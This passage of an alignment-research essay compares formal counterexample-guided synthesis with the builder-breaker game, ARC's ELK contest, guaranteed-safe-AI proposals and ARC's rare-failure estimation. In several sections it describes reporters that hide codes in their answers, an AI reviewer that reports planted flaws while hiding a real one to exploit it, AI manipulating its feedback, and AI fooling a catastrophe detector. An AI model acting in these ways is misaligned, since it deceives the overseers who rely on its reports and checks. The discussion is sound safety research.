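In the counterexample to teaching people more, the obstacle is the resources required rather than deception. A builder could object that people can learn by ordinary science anything that a neural network can learn in training. But the breaker can answer "no" whenever the builder asks whether a particular experiment would reveal the missing fact, and the authors did not see how a builder could expose a contradiction in those answers. They were more hopeful about penalizing slow reporters, because they could not rule out that a well-chosen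 set of questions would make the direct translator faster.

### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play the builder, with prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a winning strategy had to survive every counterexample on a published list, so that a breaker would need a new one to defeat it. If ARC posted a new counterexample during the contest, later entries had to survive that one too.

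ARC's list served the same purpose as the stored inputs in CEGIS but was more demanding. A CEGIS synthesizer has to handle each stored input separately. ARC listed possible features of the world, such as a predictor much larger than any human model, or tampering that no later action would reveal. A strategy had to work in a world with all of these features at once, unless the entrant could argue that some were impossible or could not occur together.

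The Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluated the early entries separately. According to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, it considered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. ARC's *ELK prize results* gives the final figures: 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, totaling $274,000. Nobody received the top prize of $50,000. ARC was surprised by the number and quality of the entries, but most explored approaches its researchers had already considered.

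A prize meant only that a proposal had survived the published list of counterexamples. ARC sorted about 90% of the entries into families and described counterexamples to each. For example, one winning proposal would penalize a reporter whose answers change a lot when the world changes only a little. Suppose a robber hides the theft by putting up a screen that shows a picture of the diamond, and does this faster on each attempt. On the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The human simulator's answer then switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe", while the direct translator's stays the same. But ARC could measure how much the world had changed only by looking inside the predictor. If the predictor stored its knowledge as a list of sentences, which it might, adding "not" to one of them would barely alter the list but could describe a very different world.

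The most popular winning idea was to reward the reporter if its answers helped a second AI with some task, such as reconstructing the predictor's internal state. One counterexample is a reporter that hides a code in its choice of words, so that its answers are useful to the second AI without being true. ARC considered such codes almost always possible, so it gave only honorable mentions to proposals that this counterexample defeated. Other entrants restricted the wording and required consistent answers. To defeat their proposals, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide its code in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC awarded these proposals prizes because it considered that a substantial extra assumption.

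These decisions took judgment, and ARC acknowledged that its standards had shifted slightly during the contest. For some entries, it was unclear whether a counterexample was new or just a variant of one on the list. In CEGIS, running the candidate on the stored inputs determines whether it fails on any of them.

Researchers still use the contrast between the two reporters. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on judgments from a range of weaker and stronger evaluators, then having it act as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. A breaker might object that the model could learn to satisfy an evaluator who is better than any in training but still misses the most sophisticated tampering. ARC now works on explaining how neural networks produce their behavior and using those explanations to detect misalignment. Christiano, who had left ARC, announced in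 *returning to arc* that he was coming back as executive director to lead this work.

### Matching the parts

The table sets each part of CEGIS and CEGAR beside its closest counterpart in Christiano's procedure and the builder-breaker game.

| Part of the formal loop | Form in CEGIS or CEGAR | Informal counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A formula or reference program | A description in words, such as "neither egregiously misaligned nor uncompetitive" |
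| Precondition | A formula that defines the valid inputs | Explicit assumptions about the world |
| Candidate | A program in CEGIS, a simplified model in CEGAR | A training algorithm or strategy |
| Candidate space | A sketch or grammar | **None.** Nobody has defined the set of permitted algorithms |
| Synthesizer | A solver or enumerator | The builder |
| Verifier | A solver or model checker that can prove a candidate correct | **None.** The breaker is an incomplete checker |
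| Counterexample | A failing input or run | A failure story, or a test case with a bad reporter |
| Stored counterexamples | A set of inputs that every new candidate must handle | Known failure stories, or the contest's published list |
| Generalizing from a failure | A constraint that rules out many candidates | A story that defeats a whole class of algorithms |
| Abstraction | A model that allows every behavior of the real system | **None.** A Bayes net is one possible case and does not cover the others |
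| Spurious counterexample | A run that the real system cannot follow | An inconsistent story |
| Replay | An exact check against the real system | Adding detail by hand, which can refute a story but not confirm it |
| Refinement | Splitting abstract states or adding predicates | Replacing an inconsistent story with a more careful one |
| Stopping with success | A proof that the candidate or system is correct | An algorithm with no known failure story |
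| Stopping because nothing works | An exhaustive search of the candidate space | A general account of why alignment is impossible |
| Guarantee that the loop ends | A finite space, or an ordering of candidates by size | **None** |

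## Which guarantees remain without a specification

Christiano's loop has no verifier, no defined candidate space and no formal specification, and each gap weakens different guarantees. Here are the five guarantees of a formal loop, with the condition that the informal loop fails to meet and what researchers can still rely on:

| Guarantee | Missing condition | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Every counterexample is real | An exact description of the AI and the world around it | A refutation, if people agree that the outcome is bad and the story can happen |
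| An accepted candidate meets the specification | A formal condition for safety and a verifier that can prove it | Evidence that is only as good as the search for failures |
| No refuted candidate returns | Proposals precise enough to check against old stories | A check on those proposals that are precise |
| The loop ends | A finite candidate space, or an ordering by size | A forecast based on how other theoretical problems turned out |
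| A report that no candidate exists is true | A defined candidate space | Impossibility results for limited classes of proposals |

A formal definition of safety would not by itself restore any of these guarantees. Only the guarantee about accepted candidates strictly depends on such a definition. The others need at most a judgment about particular outcomes, which people can often make without a definition.

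### One clear failure is enough

In a formal loop, P(x, y) is true or false for every candidate x and every case y, but a refutation uses only one of those values. An outcome that everyone agrees is bad counts against any proposal that leads to it, even if they disagree about many other outcomes. More precisely, an outcome is clearly unsafe if every reasonable formal definition of "safe" excludes it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) restricts its builder-breaker game to such outcomes by requiring that the bad reporter's answer be unambiguously wrong.

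The story must also be possible. CEGAR checks this by replaying the counterexample on an exact description of the system, and a definition of safety would not provide that description. Sometimes an experiment can help. If researchers train a small model with the proposed algorithm and it fails as predicted, the failure is real for that model, although a larger one might behave differently.

When a failure story can't be checked by replaying it, someone has to decide whether it is convincing enough to abandon an algorithm. Rohin Shah asked Christiano how he decides, and pointed out that one story seems to fit every algorithm. In that story, the designers fail to consider some circumstance, and the model learns a rule of thumb that works in all the circumstances they considered but fails in the one they missed. When that circumstance arises, the model does something unsafe.

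Christiano replied that he starts from roughly this story and then tries to explain what the rule of thumb is and why it would lead the model to kill people. He lets himself ask for more detail on any point, but only a limited number of times, since nobody could fill in a billion parameters one by one. He agreed that this takes discretion. Shah did not think they disagreed, but he could not yet reproduce Christiano's judgments, so he would have had trouble using the method.

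If Shah's general story counted as a refutation, it would rule out every proposal, and the loop would immediately end with the conclusion that alignment is impossible. If a story had to specify every parameter, no story would qualify and every proposal would pass. The standard for an acceptable story therefore partly serves as a specification, and it can likewise be too strong or too weak. At present, that standard depends partly on Christiano's intuition.

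### What a failed search is worth

Acceptance is a claim about every case, so nobody can establish it by judging outcomes one at a time. A verifier needs a formal condition to check. The condition does not have to match people's idea of safety exactly. It can reject some safe systems and still support a guarantee, as long as every system that meets it is safe, though it might rule out every competitive system.

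Without such a condition, researchers have only the fact that they looked for a failure and found none. How much this should reassure them depends on how likely they were to find a flaw. Let q be the probability, before the search, that the proposal has a flaw, and let d be the chance that the search finds a flaw if there is one. Then

Pr(flaw | nothing found) = q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

Suppose that q, the probability of a flaw before the search, is 90%. If the search would find half of all flaws, finding none lowers that probability only to 82%. If it would find 99% of them, the probability falls to 8%.

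Searching for more years can only uncover flaws that someone could think of. If one flaw in ten would never occur to anyone in the field, d cannot exceed 0.9, and the probability of a flaw stays above 47% however long the search lasts. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for alignment proposals.

Wei Dai, who has long experience with cryptography, raised a similar worry about Christiano's earlier work. Some people considered that work more promising than the research of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an older alignment organization. Dai suspected that it might look better only because it had received less criticism, and estimated that MIRI's approach had attracted at least ten times as much online discussion.

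A commenter objected that Christiano's goal covers every plausible failure story, so checking it would require understanding how the algorithm behaves. Christiano answered that once nobody can think of a failure story, researchers switch to trying to explain why none is possible. If they succeed, they may have a strong argument for safety. If not, they keep looking for both a failure story and an explanation of why there can't be one.

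Before using an algorithm where failure would be catastrophic, he would also want proofs of the key properties that can be proved. He would test the system on hostile inputs and change its training in the worst ways the safety argument still permits. He would also run experiments on other claims that rest on similar arguments, which could reveal that this style of reasoning sounds convincing but is often wrong.

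### Vague proposals can dodge old stories

CEGIS prevents a refuted program from being proposed again by requiring each new program to handle every stored input. The same rule works for alignment proposals that are precise enough that people can tell what would happen in each old story. A vague proposal is a family of algorithms, and different members may handle different stories.

In the four-bit example, c = 1 works on the input 1 but fails on 2, and c = 2 works on 2 but fails on 1. Someone who proposes "a small constant, either 1 or 2" can answer each counterexample by pointing to the version that handles it, although neither version handles both. In symbols, the proposer has shown

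∀y ∃x P(x, y)

for the stored cases y, when the loop requires ∃x ∀y P(x, y). This is the caterer's confusion between a dish that every guest can eat and a buffet with something for each of them.

To avoid this mistake, the builder has to fix the details before answering the list of old stories, and then answer all of them with the same version. A breaker can also refute a vague proposal by finding a story that defeats every version of it. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Abram Demski recommends looking for counterexamples that rule out as many similar proposals as possible. Demski regards a fussy technical objection as a sign that the proposal is plausible and now needs more precision, because a breaker who saw a deeper problem would have raised that first.

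### Stopping, and proving that nothing works

Nothing forces the informal loop to end, since builders can keep adding patches and breakers can keep adding stories. Christiano offers a forecast rather than a proof that it will end. He has found that problems in theoretical computer science surprisingly often end with either a solution or a clear account of why there is none. He thinks the worst-case version of alignment resembles those problems more than it resembles messy engineering, though he accepts that it could be as hard as P versus NP, which has remained unsolved for decades. Most of those problems had precise statements, which weakens the comparison, and Christiano acknowledges this as one of the bigger reasons for doubt.

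Showing that alignment is impossible would require an argument that covers every possible proposal, and nobody has defined that set. But researchers can define a smaller class by some property and prove a result about it. In the SmartVault example, the direct translator and the human simulator can both give the right answer in every case that people have labeled, so no training method that scores reporters only on those cases can favor the direct translator. A method would need some other basis for choosing between them, such as a preference for simpler reporters.

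This argument requires only agreement that the human simulator's answer is wrong when a fake diamond sits on the pedestal, not a list of training methods or a complete definition of honesty. Demski makes the same argument about feedback in general. Any feedback that fits the behavior people want also fits a model that has learned how the feedback process works and aims for good feedback. Demski claims that feedback cannot rule out an AI manipulating it, and warns readers not to mistake this for a prediction that an AI will do so.

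A limited result of this kind also suggests what to change. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an AI receives feedback only on its present situation, so it never receives evidence that tampering with the feedback is bad. Everitt and colleagues, whose work Demski discusses, proposed that people also judge hypothetical situations, including ones where the AI has tampered. The original argument doesn't apply to this proposal, but a breaker can object that the AI might manipulate those judges.

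### An AI as the breaker

An AI could take over the search for failures. If a language model reviews the training scheme for the vault and points out that the human simulator fits all the labels, people can check the argument themselves. Its validity doesn't depend on whether it came from a careful researcher, a careless model or a model disposed to sabotage the project.

If the AI reports nothing, the value of its silence depends on its reliability. The chance d in the formula above is now the chance that the AI both finds a flaw and reports it. Researchers could estimate this chance by planting known flaws in other proposals. If the AI reports 95 out of 100 and q is still 90%, its silence on a new proposal lowers the probability of a flaw to 31%. But this assumes that the real flaws resemble the planted ones and that the AI treats them alike. An AI that recognized the tests could report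 every planted flaw and hide a real one in order to exploit it, in which case its silence would leave the probability at 90%.

The AI may also produce a failure story that people can't check, such as one that depends on a mechanism in a neural network that no person understands. If people discard proposals on the AI's word, a mistaken or dishonest AI could eliminate the only good one, as a false counterexample can in CEGIS. Believing the AI only when it approves a proposal would be worse. It is safer to ask the AI for a smaller claim that people can test, such as a particular input on which a trained model will fail.

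### Treating a possible danger as settled

Some researchers think the breaker's job of finding possible failures distorts the search for solutions. In the comments on *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, TurnTrout argued that the game leads people to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space".

TurnTrout's example is an agent that first learns by imitating people and then receives a reward for approaching diamonds. A breaker might say that the agent could come to value the reward signal instead of diamonds, and researchers might then give up on simple rewards. TurnTrout thought the result would depend on details of training. If the first few rewards strengthen the network's concept of a diamond, that concept could guide the agent well enough that it never comes to value the reward signal. So researchers should find out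 which training settings lead to which result. They could examine which concepts inside the agent guide its decisions and how the rewards change those concepts.

Demski replied that the builder can make this argument, and that when the breaker identifies an assumption that an experiment could test, the builder can respond by running the experiment. The builder may also argue that a plan is likely, rather than certain, to work. Suppose a plan works if at least one of several coins lands heads, and the breaker objects that they might all land tails. With ten coins, the chance of all tails is about one in 1,000, which may be too high if the stakes are extreme, but with billions of coins it is negligible.

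Allowing probabilities changes what the loop has to establish. If δ is the largest acceptable risk, the builder must show that

Pr(x is unsafe) ≤ δ

A single story now refutes a proposal only if it is more likely than δ, but several less likely stories can refute it together. If δ is 1%, ten mutually exclusive stories with a 0.2% chance each add up to 2%. Demski makes the related point that one improbable counterexample may suggest many others that are collectively too probable to ignore. This standard gives the builder more room to defend a proposal, but it requires people to agree both that an outcome is bad and roughly how likely it is.

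TurnTrout conceded that the criticism applied to the game as people had usually played it, not necessarily to Demski's version. They still disagreed about how much experiments can settle. Demski doubted that observations of present systems would hold for far more capable ones. He argued that a large enough network may contain, from the start, small parts that model the training process, and that training would then have to favor other parts over them. TurnTrout expected simple features to dominate early in training and shape what the network learns later, and objected that Demski's argument would count equally against every training objective. Demski agreed that a measure of simplicity that reliably excluded models of the training process would largely solve the problem of deceptive AI, but he knew of nobody who had found one.

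### How cryptographers obtained a definition

Christiano cites cryptography as a precedent for this kind of research. He writes that cryptographers at first told stories about how someone might learn something about a secret. These stories gradually led to formal definitions, such as *semantic security*. An encryption scheme is semantically secure if an encrypted message gives an attacker with realistic computing power almost no help in working out anything about the original message except its length.

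An equivalent definition takes the form of a game. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them picked at random, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if, for every efficient attacker,

|Pr(the guess is right) − ½| is negligible

In a public-key scheme, anyone can encrypt a message, but only the owner of the secret key can decrypt it. Suppose a scheme always encrypts the same message in the same way, and an attacker must tell which of two known messages a ciphertext encrypts. The attacker can encrypt both messages, see which result matches the ciphertext, and be right every time. This one counterexample rules out every public-key scheme that does not use randomness.

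With a definition, cryptographers could prove security against every attacker it covers, provided that some mathematical problem is hard. An early proof of this general kind predates semantic security. According to MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system is as hard as factoring a large number n. MIRI warns that the label "provably secure" can still mislead, and Rabin's system is a good example.

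In that system the secret key is a pair of prime numbers whose product is n. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n, so decrypting means finding a square root. Suppose an attacker can get the owner to decrypt a few chosen messages. With n = 77, the attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and submits the remainder, 23, which has four square roots: 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the owner returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77 and so reveals the secret key. The answer 32 also works. If the owner returns 10 or 67, the attacker tries again with another number.

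Rabin's theorem is still true, but it was too weak as a specification of security. It covers attackers who have only the public key and an encrypted message, while later definitions also cover attackers who can obtain decryptions of other messages.

Dai and Christiano drew different lessons from this history. Dai pointed out that cryptographers took decades to refine "security" into definitions of this kind and then find schemes that met them, and that the first public-key schemes in use all turned out to be broken. Alignment concepts are harder to define, and alignment experiments are harder to run. Dai feared that alignment researchers would have only plausible ideas by the time they needed reliable ones, and that such ideas could do harm by making people feel safe enough to build more powerful AI.

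When Dai asked why the comparison did not make him more pessimistic, Christiano replied that security proofs usually rule out large classes of attacks, without any claim that they rule out every attack. In his experience, a theorist can quickly describe attacks that a proof does not cover, and practical systems fail mostly because people give security a low priority. He acknowledged that concrete cases of subtle, surprising errors might change his mind.

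Christiano suggested examining the published security proof for SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test. The test is whether the proof has an important gap and, if so, whether the gap was already known or an outsider or an expert would need to discover it. After a quick look, he guessed that there were gaps and that the people who wrote the proof already knew of them. If he is right, theorists can anticipate the failures even where they have not proved them impossible. That would not show that they can do the same for AI, where people have less experience of what an attack looks like.

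### Proofs about a model of the world

Some researchers want to give AI the formal components that CEGIS and CEGAR rely on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) presents a family of approaches with three parts. A *world model* describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI satisfies the specification according to the model. The guarantee might be a proof or a probability bound.

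The world model only has to describe the effects that matter to the specification. Where feasible, it should allow everything that can really happen, and more. It would then be an abstraction in CEGAR's sense, and a proof that no run of the model causes harm would also hold in the real world.

If the model leaves something out, the proof may not carry over. Suppose that the verifier proves that the chance of harm in the model is at most δ, and that there is a probability ε that the model is wrong in a way that matters. Then

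Pr(harm) ≤ δ + ε

A proof that makes δ one in a billion is worth little if ε is 1%. The bound also does not cover harms that the specification omits.

Measuring ε takes more than checking how well a model predicts. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not show that a world model is safe to use. Errors can enter through observations, memory, planning or action, and can persist when the system updates itself. Similarly, the chess simulations that lacked the 100-move rule predicted random games well but performed poorly in competent play.

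*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that an agent learn a predictive model while building a symbolic abstraction of it. A verifier could then reason about the abstraction and detect departures from the specification. The paper cites earlier systems that learned models with a measurable abstraction error. Such a measurement still depends on the situations in which it is taken.

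Critics doubt that the approach can address the dangers people worry about most. Some advocates want DNA synthesis machines to make only designs proven safe for humans. Such a proof would need a formal definition of harm to a human body and an accurate model of how the body would respond, and biologists have neither. Steve Omohundro, who supports provable safety, defends a narrower goal. He wants to protect software, hardware and cryptography by modeling them formally in tools such as Lean and proving that attackers of a specified class cannot violate specified criteria, such as keeping a key secret. Engineers already do this when the stakes are high enough, and he expects AI to make it much cheaper. The guarantee would still exclude attackers outside the specified class, as Rabin's did.

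The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has tried to put the larger idea into practice. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program originally invited teams to develop a general-purpose workflow for building AI with such guarantees. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped choosing a team for the main phase because several frontier models in a row had exceeded expectations, and the program's leaders had come to doubt that a dedicated team of machine-learning researchers was worth funding.

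ARIA first moved its effort to the mathematical and software tools, then toward applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* now divides the program between long-term research on formal methods that use AI and teams that apply current tools to real problems. Engineers in fields like chip design already have usable specifications, so the change makes success more likely, but it leaves open how to specify safety for an AI that acts in the world at large.

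### Estimating failures that testing would miss

ARC has chosen a different formal target, a way to estimate how often a neural network will fail without waiting for it to do so. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) begins with a simple loop. Developers build a detector C that labels an AI's outputs as catastrophic or not, perhaps from a group of language models that investigate each output. One procedure searches for a distribution D of inputs that makes catastrophes more common, while another trains the AI, M, to make them rarer. Both use the quantity

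E[C(M(x))], for x drawn from D

which is the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe.

The loop has two weaknesses. An AI that is smarter than the detector might fool it, and random testing is too slow if catastrophes are rare. ARC's recent work is mostly about the second problem. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each independently with a probability of one in a million. The combined probability is 10⁻¹⁸, so random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to find one case. Someone who knew this structure could estimate the three probabilities separately, with about three million samples in all, and multiply them.

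The *matching sampling principle* is ARC's conjecture that knowledge of a network's structure can always replace sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk by an ARC researcher, describes it roughly as the claim that whatever random sampling can estimate, a method based on structure can estimate at least as well. The fuller statement has this form:

1. For every network architecture, there is an estimator G.
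2. For every setting θ of the network's weights, there is an explanation π of its structure that is not much longer than θ itself.
3. For every level of precision ε, G uses π to estimate the network's average output in about the time it takes to run the network 1/ε² times.
4. Its average squared error is no larger than that of averaging 1/ε² random runs.
5. The estimator is "mechanistic".

One counterexample was enough to show that the first version of ARC's specification was too weak. The explanation π could contain the right answer, and G could copy it. To prevent this, ARC gave the network a second input, c, and required accurate estimates on average over random values of c. A short explanation cannot list the answers for all of them.

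The word "mechanistic" still has no formal definition. ARC's working idea is that a mechanistic estimator may never assume that cases it has not examined resemble those it has. Suppose a network has 2ⁿ possible inputs, a rough analysis predicts an average output of 0, and the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs the estimator tries. A sampling method would estimate an average of 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2ⁿ, because it has learned about only 100 inputs, unless π explains why the others should give the same output. An AI that behaves well in every test and badly elsewhere could fool the sampling method but should not fool the mechanistic estimator.

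Matching the accuracy of sampling is also a weak requirement for very rare events. If a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion, a million random samples give a mean squared error of about 10⁻¹⁵. Always guessing zero gives an error of 10⁻¹⁸, which is a thousand times smaller, even though the guess is useless. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates the problem with a combination lock that almost never opens. ARC hopes an estimator that at least matches sampling on every network will do far better on trained networks, because they contain much more structure.

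So far ARC has results for simpler cases. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* covers basic networks whose weights are still random. At a fixed depth, its best algorithm's speedup over sampling grows in proportion to the network's width. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the algorithms beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, in some cases with less than a hundredth of the computation. They sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% even when the event was a hundred times too rare for sampling to detect on a similar budget.

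The method does not yet work on trained networks because it ignores the patterns that training creates. ARC compares its result to the first step in a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. It has started a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve the algorithms for random networks.

Finding the explanation π is a separate problem. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from running it. If a trained network's structure could be hidden this way, studying the finished weights would reveal little. ARC therefore plans to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms.

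Even if all of this worked, the result would be an estimate, not a proof, because ARC's methods rely on assumptions, such as independence, that can be wrong. It would also estimate how often the detector reports a catastrophe, so the detector would still stand in for the missing specification. In a later overview, one of ARC's researchers says the plan needs "something to align to", meaning a mathematically defined function that scores outputs or states of the world, and calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.
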